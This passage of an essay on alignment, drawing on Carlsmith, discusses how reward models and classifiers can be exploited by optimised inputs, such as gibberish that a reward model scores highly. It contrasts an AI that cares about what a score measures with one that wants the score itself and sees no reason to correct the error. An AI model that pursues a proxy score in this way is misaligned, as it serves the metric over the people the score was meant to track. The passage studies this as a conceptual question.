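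A third difference is that a capable AI might notice that someone is exploiting it, while an image classifier can't. Many language models could presumably recognize that the gibberish isn't a story about a girl and her dog, even though a reward model scores it highly. Carlsmith similarly observes that a current image model produces something quite reasonable when asked for the most cat-like image possible, whereas a gradient search on a classifier might not. He isn't sure whether asking or searching is the better test of a system's concept, since people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them either.

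Knowing about the error helps only if the AI cares about what the score was meant to measure. An AI that wants people's lives to go well would have a reason to distrust an outcome that scores well because of 2,500 faint signs, and to ask someone before acting. If it wanted the score itself, it could understand the same facts and still have no reason to correct anything. Similarly, people know that artificial sweeteners contain no sugar, but they don't think of enjoying them as a mistake, even though a taste for sweetness probably evolved because sugar provided energy.
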